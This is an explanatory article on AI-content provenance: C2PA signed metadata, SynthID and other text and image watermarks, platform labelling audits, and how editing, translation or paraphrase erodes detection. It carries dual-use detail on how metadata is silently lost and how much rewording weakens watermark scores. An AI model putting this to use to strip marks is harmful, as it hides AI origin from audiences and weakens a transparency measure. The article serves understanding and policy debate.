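# Should AI systems help remove the marks that show content was made by AI?

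## What is being asked when someone asks an AI to strip provenance?

Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and what people or software have since done to it. Companies that build generative AI now attach provenance to the pictures, recordings and text their systems produce, so that people can later check whether AI was involved. A mark is any signal, visible or machine-readable, that AI made or changed the content.

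European law has done much to spread these marks. The EU's AI Act has required the companies behind generators to mark their output since 2 August 2026. There is also a voluntary guide to compliance, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the European Commission introduced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Around 190 organisations have signed it, according to *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

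Users bring content back to these same systems and ask for changes. Some want the mark removed, while others want an unrelated change, such as moving a comma or translating a page into Spanish, that may remove the mark anyway. Stripping means removing a mark or making it unreadable, whether on purpose or as a side effect.

### Four kinds of mark

A visible label is a logo, caption or spoken notice that people can see or hear without special software. The Code of Practice provides a free icon based on the letters "AI" and prescribes a short spoken disclaimer at the start of audio. Providers do not always insist on visible labels. The news site Android Authority reported that in August 2026 Google gave users of its Gemini assistant a switch that turns off the visible logo on images, videos and music but leaves the invisible marks in place. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible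 watermark* mentions an exception for countries that require a visible mark. So a person who asks for a picture without the logo may want something the provider already offers in a settings menu.

Signed metadata is stored in the file alongside the picture, sound or text, and can include details such as the date, device, place or author. OpenAI and Anthropic both write their AI records in the format of C2PA, an open technical standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A signed C2PA record attached to a file is called a Content Credential. The signature lets software check who issued the record and whether anyone has altered it since, but does not prevent the record from being removed. Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard for ordinary photographs, so a Content Credential is evidence of AI origin only if its contents indicate that AI was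 used.

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself, in word choices or pixels. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue equally well with "overcast" or "grey". A secret key determines the choice, and many such choices form a pattern that no reader notices. A detector, which is software that checks content for a given mark, can find the pattern if it has the right key. SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks for text, images, audio and video. OpenAI uses it for images and audio, and Anthropic uses a version of it for text. Watermarks matter most for plain text in a chat window or on a web page, because such text has no file structure to hold metadata.

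The provider can also keep a record on its own servers. This can be a log, which is a verbatim copy of the system's output, or a fingerprint, which is a condensed description that software can look up even after someone has altered the picture or recording. Someone who has only the file can't delete the record, though changing the content enough may prevent a match. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US standards institute, said that researchers had barely studied how well provider records work, how they scale or how they affect privacy. The Code of Practice makes these records optional and does not accept them as a substitute for the other marks.

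A mark gives less information than people tend to assume. OpenAI's help page *Provenance signals in content processed by OpenAI tools* explains that a detected signal is evidence that an OpenAI tool processed the content. The signal does not show how much of the work the tool did, who asked for it, who owns the result or whether any of it is true. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that people often use Claude to proofread, translate or convert material from elsewhere, and that the output can carry a Claude mark even when the ideas and original text came from someone else.

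### The parties

NIST describes three stages in the life of synthetic content: creation, publication and consumption. Most of the actors have a role in these stages. The provider is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. The user is whoever types the request. A user whose purposes are not purely private, such as a newspaper or an advertising agency, is also a deployer and has some disclosure duties of its own under European law.

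When content is published, online platforms and search engines can display its mark to readers, but they can also lose the mark while processing an upload. This is one reason the Code of Practice encourages platform operators to preserve metadata. One company may fill several of these roles. Google, for example, builds generators and runs a search engine and a video platform.

The mark exists for the people the content eventually reaches, but they have no part in the conversation where someone asks an AI to remove it.

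Makers of removal tools work outside this path. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) described a market that appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement, including one free project that already had more than 4,500 endorsements on a code-sharing site. Nobody could verify the makers' claims because Anthropic had not yet released a detector. Their stated motives vary. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, wrote about a developer who released such a tool and denied that he meant to enable fraud.

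### From "correct my grammar" to "so that nobody can tell"

Some of the most common requests people make of AI, such as translation and editing, can affect a mark. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analysed conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share. Translation was the most frequent specific task, at 9.06% of conversations, and editing or critiquing text that the user supplied made up 8.07%. In *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which covers Microsoft's workplace assistant M365 Copilot Chat, editing text accounts for almost a quarter of all use. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) reproduces students' instructions to ChatGPT about their own coursework, including "reword to make more sense", followed by a sentence from an essay. These figures do not measure how often people try to remove a mark, but they give an idea of how much everyday work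 a blanket rule against rewording would prohibit.

When a user asks an AI system to correct the grammar in text a person wrote, there is no watermark to remove. The system may add one, although Anthropic warns that a handful of corrections might be too few to carry a detectable one. If AI wrote the text, light editing probably leaves some of the watermark in place.

A request to translate a text goes further, because the system chooses every word of the new version. OpenAI lists translation among the changes that can make its watermark undetectable. But a translation by Claude carries Claude's own watermark, so the new text is still marked, though perhaps by a different company. Because of this re-marking, in which a generator puts its own mark on whatever it rewrites or edits, a request can destroy one piece of evidence of AI involvement and create another.

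A request to "delete the location from this photo" is about privacy. The photo's metadata can hold both the location and a record that AI edited the image, and a careless edit may remove both. The Code of Practice encourages providers to keep privacy-sensitive details in a separate part of the metadata, so that a user could remove them without removing the AI record.

Someone who asks an AI to "remove the record that shows AI made this" wants the mark itself gone. Removing it leaves the picture looking exactly the same and changes only what other people can find out about it.

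"Reword this so that nobody can tell" is harder to interpret because "nobody" is ambiguous. The user may have in mind a detector that looks for a watermark, or a style-based detector such as the commercial product Pangram, which has no key and estimates from phrasing alone whether text came from an AI. The user may also be thinking of an editor who is tired of chatbot prose. Stock phrases are not marks, since nobody put them there as a signal, so a request to make a paragraph sound less mechanical is not necessarily a request to strip anything. Rewording becomes laundering when its purpose is to make AI-made content appear to have no AI origin.

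### Doing it, building a tool for it, explaining it

An AI system can do the removal itself. The user uploads a picture or pastes a passage, and the system returns it without the mark. This removes the mark from one item, and because the provider's own system produces the new version, that system can mark it again.

Writing software that removes the marks is a bigger form of help than removing them from a single file. Anyone who has the program can run it on any number of files, and the provider never sees those files, so it can't re-mark them. A system that refuses to clean one picture but writes a script for cleaning thousands has therefore refused the smaller request and granted the larger one.

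The law has long treated circumvention tools separately from acts of circumvention. The US rules on breaking the digital locks around copyrighted works, printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, set damages "per act of circumvention, device, product, component, offer, or performance of service". The Code of Practice likewise has a separate clause committing signatories not to market or promote tools "whose purpose is to circumvent" machine-readable marks. The word "purpose" matters because an ordinary photo editor, which isn't made to remove marks, can also lose a Content Credential.

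The third form of help is explanation, which ranges from general information to working instructions, with no natural boundary between them. The help pages of OpenAI and Anthropic both give general information, naming kinds of change that can make a mark unreadable, because anyone who checks content needs to know that a missing mark proves little. A journalist who asks whether watermarks survive translation wants the same kind of information for the same reason. Someone who asks for a working procedure against a particular detector wants something much closer to the removal itself, since they would only have to follow the steps.

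### A photographer's mark is a different matter

Photographers and picture agencies mark their work to show who owns it, such as with a semi-transparent name across a stock-photo preview. People usually call these marks watermarks too, so they can be confused with the marks that show content was made by AI. Sherrer (2025), in *Google's Newest AI Model Can Remove Watermarks from Photos*, reported that users had found Google's experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash very good at erasing ownership marks, including those of Getty Images, and at filling in the picture underneath. In the same edit, the model added a small blue diamond in the corner to show that AI had been used.

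Removing an ownership mark wrongs the owner. US copyright law protects "copyright management information", which includes a work's title, the names of its author and owner, and the terms of use. The law forbids intentionally removing this information without authority while knowing that the removal will help or conceal an infringement. In civil cases, having reasonable grounds to know is enough. Courts can award between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation.

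Marks of AI origin tell the audience that content was made by AI. Anthropic states that its watermark and file credentials do not identify the user, and that the watermark has no bearing on who owns the output. When such a mark is removed, the audience loses that information. A photographer can authorise the removal of her name from her own picture, but even a user who owns an AI-made picture outright cannot consent on behalf of everyone who will later see it.

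### Aim and side effect

The Code of Practice distinguishes between losing a mark and deliberately removing it. Signatories agree to retain existing metadata marks where they can and to refrain from "intentionally altering or removing" them, with an exception for good-faith processing that has to change the metadata. The Code makes a similar distinction in its test for durable marks. It lists cropping, paraphrasing and repeated translation among typical operations that marks should withstand, and deals separately with malicious behaviour such as deliberate removal. A paraphrase could be a typical operation or a deliberate attempt to remove a mark, and the finished text would not show which.

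Suppose an AI system refused every request that might remove a mark, whatever the user's aim. It could not translate, shorten or polish anything, since any passage a user pastes in might carry a watermark. Based on the Copilot figures, it would refuse up to a quarter of the work people bring to it, including all such work on text that never had a mark.

A translation that happens to destroy a watermark deprives the reader of the same information as deliberate removal, but the two requests give the user different things. A translation is useful whether or not the text ever had a watermark. Deleting an AI record gives the user only the record's absence, so the system cannot treat the loss as a side effect of some other service. The user may still have a decent reason to want the record gone. Anthropic concedes that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude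 heavily edited, and a writer may want to remove a mark that gives readers the wrong idea.

A bigger problem for any rule based on users' aims is that users can leave their aims out of the request. "Reword this" and "reword this so that nobody can tell" may produce the same paragraph, and a user who is refused the second request can make the first instead.

Whether a system can tell from the content itself that a mark is present depends on the type of mark. C2PA is an open standard, so a system that receives a file can read its Content Credential and carry it over into the edited version. The Code of Practice's duty of retention covers only metadata that open standards make recognisable. With text watermarks, each provider holds its own key, and Anthropic's key cannot show whether another company's model wrote a passage. A system asked to reword a pasted paragraph therefore usually cannot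 tell whether the paragraph contains a watermark.

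## How does signed metadata record AI origin, and how is it lost?

C2PA's design for Content Credentials makes alteration easy to detect, but removal can easily go unnoticed. C2PA (2026) set out this design in version 2.3 of its technical specification in January and released version 2.4 in April.

### What a Content Credential contains

The basic unit is the assertion, a single statement about the file. One assertion might describe the camera, another might hold a small preview, and another might list the actions that people or software took on the picture. When a generator makes a new picture, it records an action called "created", with the time, the name of the tool and a code for the type of source. The codes come from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry.

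C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026), a white paper based on version 2.4, calls this code the main machine-readable signal of AI origin. The code for a picture made entirely by AI is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". Other codes cover a photograph that AI has enhanced, a composite with at least one AI-made element, and edits by a person. Generators can also record the model's name, the prompt, or the region of a picture that AI changed.

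One assertion ties the record to the file with a hash, a short string that software computes from the file's data. Changing a single pixel changes the string. Without the hash, anyone could copy the record from a genuine photograph onto a fake.

The software then writes a claim, which lists the assertions, and signs it with a private key. The signature comes with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the key's holder. C2PA maintains a list of trusted certificate authorities. The assertions, claim and signature make up a manifest, and a file can carry several manifests.

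*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), describes three steps for checking a file. The verifier first looks for a signed manifest. It then checks that the signature is valid and that the signer's certificate is on a trust list. Finally, it recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If every check passes, the user knows who signed the manifest and that the file has not changed since. The checks do not show whether the manifest's assertions are true, so the user still has to decide how far to trust the signer.

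### How the record grows, and how parts of it can go

When C2PA-aware software edits a picture, it keeps the old manifest and adds a new one. The new manifest starts with an "opened" action and an "ingredient" entry that points to the earlier version as the parent. If someone pastes an AI-made sky into a photograph, the sky becomes an ingredient too. If the sky has no manifest, the software can still record that it is AI-made, provided that information is available. The picture's history is a chain of manifests. Only the newest manifest's hash should match the current file, since the older hashes describe earlier versions.

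According to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*, supported tools in its CX Enterprise suite attach C2PA metadata to AI-made and AI-edited content by default, and customers cannot turn this off.

The standard lets people remove individual assertions, which is called redaction. The signature covers the claim, and the claim refers to each assertion by its hash instead of containing it, so software can delete one assertion without breaking the signature or affecting the other assertions' hashes. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, the editing software records the redaction in the new manifest so that a verifier can distinguish a declared redaction from tampering.

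The specification's example of an ordinary photograph has the location in one assertion, while AI origin belongs in the list of actions. An AI system can therefore delete the location from a picture at a user's request and leave the AI record intact and verifiable.

### One image, from generator to download

When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street, OpenAI's software writes a "created" action with the code for AI-made media, computes the hash and signs the claim. A verifier then reports that the record is valid, that OpenAI issued it and that it labels the picture as AI-made. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes a similar record for a clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. That record included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI".

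The user then brightens the picture in an editor that supports C2PA and exports it. The verifier now reports a valid record from the editing software, with a human edit as the latest action and an AI-made picture from OpenAI as the parent. A verifier that showed only the latest entry would mislead viewers by leaving out the picture's AI origin. If the editor did not support C2PA and left the old manifest in the changed file, the hash would no longer match, and the verifier would report an invalid record.

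Next, the user posts the picture on a social platform, which compresses and resizes it. The picture looks the same to people scrolling past, but the file's data has changed, so the old hash no longer matches. To keep the history verifiable, the platform would have to add its own signed manifest, as the editor did. Many platforms drop the record instead. They may read it first and put an AI label on the post, but that label is part of the platform's page and may not stay with the file.

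Finally, another user downloads the picture and runs it through a verifier, which finds no Content Credential, just as it would find none in a photo from an old phone.

### Invalid is a warning, absent is nothing

An invalid record shows that the file or the record has changed since signing, but a checker learns almost nothing from a missing one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore treats a record as evidence only when it is present, and recommends using it alongside watermarks, logs and contracts. Someone who wants to hide that a picture came from AI can delete the record without forging anything, which leaves an ordinary file with no invalid record to make later recipients suspicious.

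One response would be to treat a missing record as suspicious. *From Forensics to Ecosystems (2026)* says this works only if people attach records to everything, including content made without AI, and every site that hosts content preserves them. That is a long way off. C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard, but Young and colleagues still expect most files to have no provenance that a verifier could recover. They also worry that as credentials spread, audiences will start to doubt anything without one, and a bystander who films a human rights abuse on a cheap phone would then have trouble being believed.

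Even the protection against alteration is weaker than the design suggests. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) found that some alterations escape detection and that approved verifiers sometimes disagree about the same file. Records can also fail with age. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The specification's stated aim is for records with a trusted timestamp to remain verifiable indefinitely.

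### What platforms do with the record

The Washington Post posted its Sora clip to eight platforms in October 2025, using the default settings. None of them kept the Content Credential or let users see it, even though some belong to Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are on C2PA's steering committee. Only YouTube disclosed anything. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to open. The test used only one clip, so the sample is tiny.

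The online publication Indicator ran a larger test of labelling that same month, publishing 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best with images, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. However, a missing label does not prove that a platform ignored the metadata. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

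Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and found that every platform except Instagram had improved. Part of the remaining gap arose because AI origin was recorded in incompatible ways. IPTC explained that Meta's generator put its AI code in an ordinary metadata field. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of those images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

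The most recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), took place in September 2026, after the EU's marking duty had begun to apply. The researchers used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Using four public checking methods, they found machine-readable marks in 15 of the files. They then uploaded the files to four platforms and checked for automatic labels 24 hours later. The platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

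| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Share labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | about half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The two columns can't be read as a straightforward trend, because the September test used more generators and far fewer files, all from one account per platform, and a label on Instagram or YouTube sometimes appears only in the post's description. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini, but TikTok missed both files from OpenAI, although each carried a Content Credential that verified correctly and TikTok lists C2PA metadata among the signals it uses. Less than two months earlier, C2PA (2026) had welcomed TikTok to its steering committee and praised its experience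 with the standard.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched for topics such as war, police and migrants, and identified 43 deepfakes among 400 posts by other people. Platforms had labelled 14 of them. An earlier study by AI Forensics, a research organisation, found labels on about half of the AI imagery in TikTok search results and on 23% of the AI imagery on Instagram, where the sample was only 13 examples. These figures matter more to audiences than the upload tests do, but they are harder to interpret because nobody knows whether an unlabelled deepfake ever had a mark, whether its creator removed it, or whether the platform overlooked it.

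The September audit also tested whether marks survive being posted on a platform. The researchers downloaded their own posts where they could, and found that the platforms had removed most of the original marks. TikTok consistently added its own AI record to the files, including a Content Credential, and YouTube did so for some files. These records show that AI was involved even when the generator's own record is gone. A Californian duty to retain records takes effect in January 2027, which will give large platforms less freedom to discard them.

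### OpenAI's second layer

OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could find the original marks that survived. Both tools look for SynthID, which does not depend on metadata.

Because of this difference, OpenAI puts both a Content Credential and a SynthID watermark in images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its programming interface. The metadata can hold more information, but in OpenAI's words, "SynthID helps preserve a signal when metadata does not survive." Anyone can upload an image or audio file to OpenAI's public checking page, which reports whether it finds the metadata, the watermark or neither. If someone downloaded the picture of the flooded street from a platform that had dropped its metadata, the page might still find the watermark, but the result would no longer include the time of creation or the later human edit.

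Finding neither metadata nor a watermark doesn't rule out AI origin. According to OpenAI, one of its own images could produce no signal because the metadata is gone, the watermark has degraded, the image came from an unsupported source, or it predates the marks.

Many generators offer no such fallback. Only four of the 17 files in the September audit carried a SynthID watermark: two from Gemini, one from ChatGPT and one from the video company Runway. Without their metadata, most of the others had no machine-readable mark that the researchers' tools could detect.

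### Linking the watermark to the record

Young and colleagues studied how to combine the layers so that the watermark leads back to the full record. The provider stores a copy of each manifest on a server and hides an identifier in the picture. If the file loses its metadata, a verifier can read the identifier and fetch the stored manifest. Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in its success, but the researchers are frank about how often the combination falls short.

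The researchers also considered fingerprints, which let software look up a picture by its appearance. They listed 60 combinations of results that a verifier could get from all three methods after various edits, errors and attacks. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the provider had signed and that the record was unchanged. In those 20, either the manifest is still attached and passes every check, or the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. Both cases assume that the provider created and signed the content in a secure online environment. The researchers consider high confidence infeasible for records from a conventional offline device, such as a camera without special security hardware.

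The requirement for a matching hash is hard to meet because a platform that re-encodes a picture changes its data. The watermark may still lead to the right manifest, but the hash will not match. The study classes such a mismatch as low confidence. It advises makers of verifiers to consider showing the public only high-confidence results and to leave weaker signals to forensic investigators.

OpenAI's checking page is more permissive and reports that an OpenAI tool generated an image even if it finds only a watermark. A newspaper needs the hash to check whether it has the exact file someone signed, but a reader who only wants to know whether AI was involved does not. Microsoft's rule would hide a useful answer from that reader in what is probably the most common case, a picture downloaded from social media.

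The study makes a stronger case against displaying unsigned metadata, which it calls insecure provenance. The ordinary fields for a photograph's date or place and the field Meta used for its AI code carry no signature, so anyone can change them without leaving a trace. Young and colleagues warn that laws requiring platforms to display any provenance in a recognised format could end up spreading manipulated information. They want platforms to distinguish signed information from unsigned.

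They also show why a surviving watermark is a poor replacement for the whole record. If someone makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine news photograph, a full Content Credential can include a thumbnail of the original and the region that changed, so a viewer can judge that the edit was unimportant. A checker that reads only the watermark may report that AI generated or modified the picture, and people who want to discredit the photograph can cite that result.

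## How does a watermark sit inside text or an image, and how much editing does it survive?

A watermark sits in details that a reader or viewer would not notice, and a detector can find it only if enough of those details survive editing.

### Choosing words with a key

A language model writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "gray" has a probability of 50%, the software picks it about half the time.

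Ordinary software takes the random number for this pick from an arbitrary generator, while watermarking software computes it from a secret key and the last few tokens of the text. The computed number, called a seed, looks random without the key, but anyone with the key and the text can compute it again. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players move by successive digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves look random, but someone who knows pi and has a record of the game can work out where the numbers came from.

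The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It recomputes the seed at each position in the text and scores how well the token there fits the key. If the average score is unusually high over many positions, the key probably influenced the text.

The idea goes back to Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who spent two years on leave at OpenAI. His November 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, described a working prototype that needed a few hundred tokens to give a reasonable signal. He also explained why OpenAI might prefer a watermark to a database of everything its model had written. Checking a text against the database could reveal how other people had used the system, and a match would mean little for text that anyone might produce, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

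OpenAI never deployed the scheme. Aaronson writes in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the company worried, among other things, that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor. Google deployed a scheme he calls "extremely similar" and has marked Gemini's text since 2024. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, notes that this caused almost no controversy, whereas angry users said they would cancel after Anthropic's announcement two years later. OpenAI's worry was reasonable, but it matters less now that European law requires all its competitors there to mark their output.

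Every scheme of this kind needs the model to have more than one plausible word to choose from. Entropy measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread across the possible words. If someone asks for the capital of Germany, "Berlin" has nearly all the probability and will appear whatever the seed is, so it is no evidence that the key was used. In a description of the weather, dozens of words may be almost interchangeable, so the key can influence which one the model picks.

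### The tournament in SynthID-Text

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the scheme Google uses in Gemini. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. In the paper's experiments, the software derives the seed from the key and the last four tokens, then uses the seed to run a knockout tournament between candidate words.

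In *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*, Raschka gives an example where the text so far ends with "cold and" and the model considers four possible next words. The seed assigns each word a random 0 or 1 for every round of the tournament.

| Word | Model's probability | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gray | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 15% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
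| cloudy | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The software draws eight words according to the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. In Raschka's example, "gray" appears four times, "overcast" twice, and "gloomy" and "cloudy" once each. The software pairs the words, advances the one in each pair with the higher number for that round, and settles ties at random. In the first round, one "gray" beats an "overcast", while "cloudy" beats another "gray" on a tie. In the second round, only "overcast" has a 1, so it beats a "gray". Another "gray" then beats "overcast" in the final because it has a 1 in the third round.

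To check a text later, the detector recomputes the three numbers for each word in it. "Gray" contributes 1, 0 and 1. The text's score is the average of all these numbers. Text written without the key averages about 0.5, since zeros and ones are equally likely. Marked text averages more because words with ones tend to win. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Extra rounds provide more evidence per word, but each round uses up some of the available entropy, so the later ones add less.

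Averaged over all seeds, the tournament picks each word exactly as often as it would come up without a watermark. The zeros and ones are unrelated to what the words mean, so before the seed is known, each of the eight entrants has the same chance of winning, and a word with half the entries wins half the time. An alternative setting puts more than two words in each match, which makes the watermark stronger but lowers quality somewhat.

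Google tested the quality-preserving version on live traffic by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the rate of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and the rate of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%. Both differences slightly favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. These ratings are a crude measure, but in a controlled study, raters who compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions also showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. In a test on a small model, the watermark increased the time per token by only 0.57%. Dathathri and colleagues do report that it makes answers to the same question somewhat less varied.

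### A worked example

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme without a tournament, which makes the arithmetic of detection easier to follow. In a simplified version, the key selects a different half of the vocabulary at each step, and the software nudges the model towards the words in that half.

Someone who writes 200 words without the key will use a favoured word about half the time, so the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07 (the square root of 200 × ½ × ½). Suppose a marked text of the same length has 130 favoured words, which is 4.24 standard deviations above the expected count. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would have a count that high by chance.

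If a person then replaces half of the words, the 100 remaining words still include about 65 favoured ones, and the 100 new words include about 50, since the person doesn't know the key. The expected total is 115, only 2.12 standard deviations above the 100 expected in unmarked text. About one unmarked text in 50 would score at least that high, so the result is only weak evidence of a watermark.

| Text | Expected favoured words if unmarked | Favoured words in this text | Score in standard deviations |
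|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, marked | 100 | 130 | 4.24 |
| 200 words, half replaced | 100 | 115 | 2.12 |
| 800 words, half replaced | 400 | 460 | 4.24 |

The last row shows how a longer text can make up for editing. In a text four times as long, the surplus of favoured words is four times as large, but the standard deviation only doubles, to 14.14. The score therefore grows with the square root of the length. If editing halves the surplus per word, the detector needs four times as much text to reach the same score.

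### How much editing real schemes survive

Editing weakens real watermarks more than this example suggests, because the score at each position also depends on the neighbouring words. When the seed comes from the previous four tokens, changing one token can disturb five scores, its own and those of the next four.

Light editing still leaves plenty of evidence of the watermark. *ByteMark* (2026), a paper on a newer scheme, reports a test of SynthID after researchers deleted 15% of the words at random or inserted random tokens amounting to 15% of the text. The AUC was above 0.95 after each kind of edit. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

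A detector with a high AUC can still miss an edited text, according to the same paper. The detector's operator has to choose a cut-off score, and editing can push marked texts below it even if they still score higher than nearly all human writing. Lowering the cut-off would catch more of them but also lead to more false accusations. At the 1% false-positive rate that Dathathri and colleagues used in their main comparison, a detector would flag 10,000 out of a million human texts. They also describe a detector that can leave a text unclassified when its score is unclear, which seems better for anyone who has to act on the result.

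The most informative study of heavier rewriting is still *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), in which volunteers rewrote watermarked passages to try to remove the watermark. They weakened it considerably, but it was usually detectable again once the detector had about 800 tokens, even at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. When a language model did the paraphrasing, the AUC stayed above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts of 600. Paraphrases tend to reuse phrases from the original, and each reused phrase keeps a little of the watermark's pattern. The watermark was also detectable, with an AUC above 0.95, when the researchers placed 150 watermarked tokens inside a human text of 600.

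Today's watermarks probably survive editing less well than these results suggest. The default scheme in the study computed its seed from one preceding token, so each edit did less damage than it would to a scheme that uses four. The scheme also shifted the model's probabilities, which gives a stronger signal than leaving them unchanged. At the other extreme, *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) found the watermark from a test configuration of SynthID in only about 20% of marked texts, and nearly all of those lost it after a complete paraphrase.

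Differences in the kind of text explain much of the disagreement. In *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) could still detect their watermark in text from two models after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens. They could detect it in only about a quarter of the responses from a third model, Alpaca-7B, whose answers had lower entropy (more predictable wording) and a median length of around 100 tokens. The Alpaca result is a better guide to short chatbot answers, and detection may be harder with newer models. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next word, which leaves less room for a watermark.

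Researchers are still improving how well text watermarks survive editing. The scheme in *TTMark* (2026) takes pairs of tokens into account. When 30% of each passage was reworded, it raised the detection rate for SynthID-type marks by 13.3 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A more ambitious approach ties the mark to the meaning of the text, so that the mark would remain when the same idea is put in different words. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) tests schemes of this type after paraphrase, translation into German and French, and edits to as many as half the words. Detection still declined as the edits increased. Aaronson regards a mark at the level of ideas as an open research question, including how to define it.

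### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 for future models only. By early December it listed 19 models that support the watermark, from Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 back to the much older Opus 3. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide, in its own products and, for almost all of these models, through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Six of the older models may not carry it reliably if a developer changes the default settings for choosing words.

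The watermark is weak wherever Claude has few choices to make. A short passage contains too few words for a reliable score, which is a problem for all such schemes and helps explain the 200-token threshold in the EU's rules. Factual writing often allows only one word, such as "*Mathematica*" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*". In code, a different term could break the program, so a watermark fits mostly in comments and other arbitrary wording.

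Proofreading leaves nearly all of the writer's words in place. In the simplified scheme above, if Claude changes ten words in a 200-word letter, the expected surplus is one and a half favoured words, or about 0.2 standard deviations, which no detector could distinguish from chance.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the concern that communications teams who use Claude to clean up, translate or format a press release could leave an AI signature in a document that people drafted. The text watermark poses little risk of this when the clean-up is light. The concern is justified for translation, because every word is Claude's even though the facts, argument and structure came from the press office.

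The mark on a translation may still be fainter than the mark on an essay of the same length, because a faithful translation has to follow the original, which limits the choice of words. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) treats translation as a hard case for this reason. One method in its comparison detected watermarks in translations almost perfectly, but quality fell by about 6 percentage points on a standard automatic measure. Anthropic promises that its watermark has no practical effect on quality, so it presumably can't use a method that lowers quality that much.

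The simplified scheme also shows why the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. The detector only counts favoured words, regardless of who wrote the first draft. Suppose Claude writes a 400-word article and a journalist replaces half of the words. Another journalist writes a 400-word article and Claude replaces half of the words. Each article now has 200 words from Claude and 200 from a person, so each has an expected 230 favoured words, which is 3 standard deviations above the 200 expected by chance.

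Anthropic concedes that replacing every word will remove the watermark, but says it is then arguable whether the text still counts as AI-generated. A teacher might still count such an essay as AI-generated, since it could keep Claude's argument and structure.

### Watermarks in images

The image version of SynthID works differently, adding the watermark after the picture is generated. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two neural networks. The encoder makes slight changes to the picture, which people should not be able to see. The decoder later checks a picture for those changes without needing the original. By October 2025 Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

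SynthID's encoder works on finished pictures, so Google can use it with any image generator. It can also mark a photograph that a person took and AI only retouched, so a SynthID result alone doesn't show how much AI contributed.

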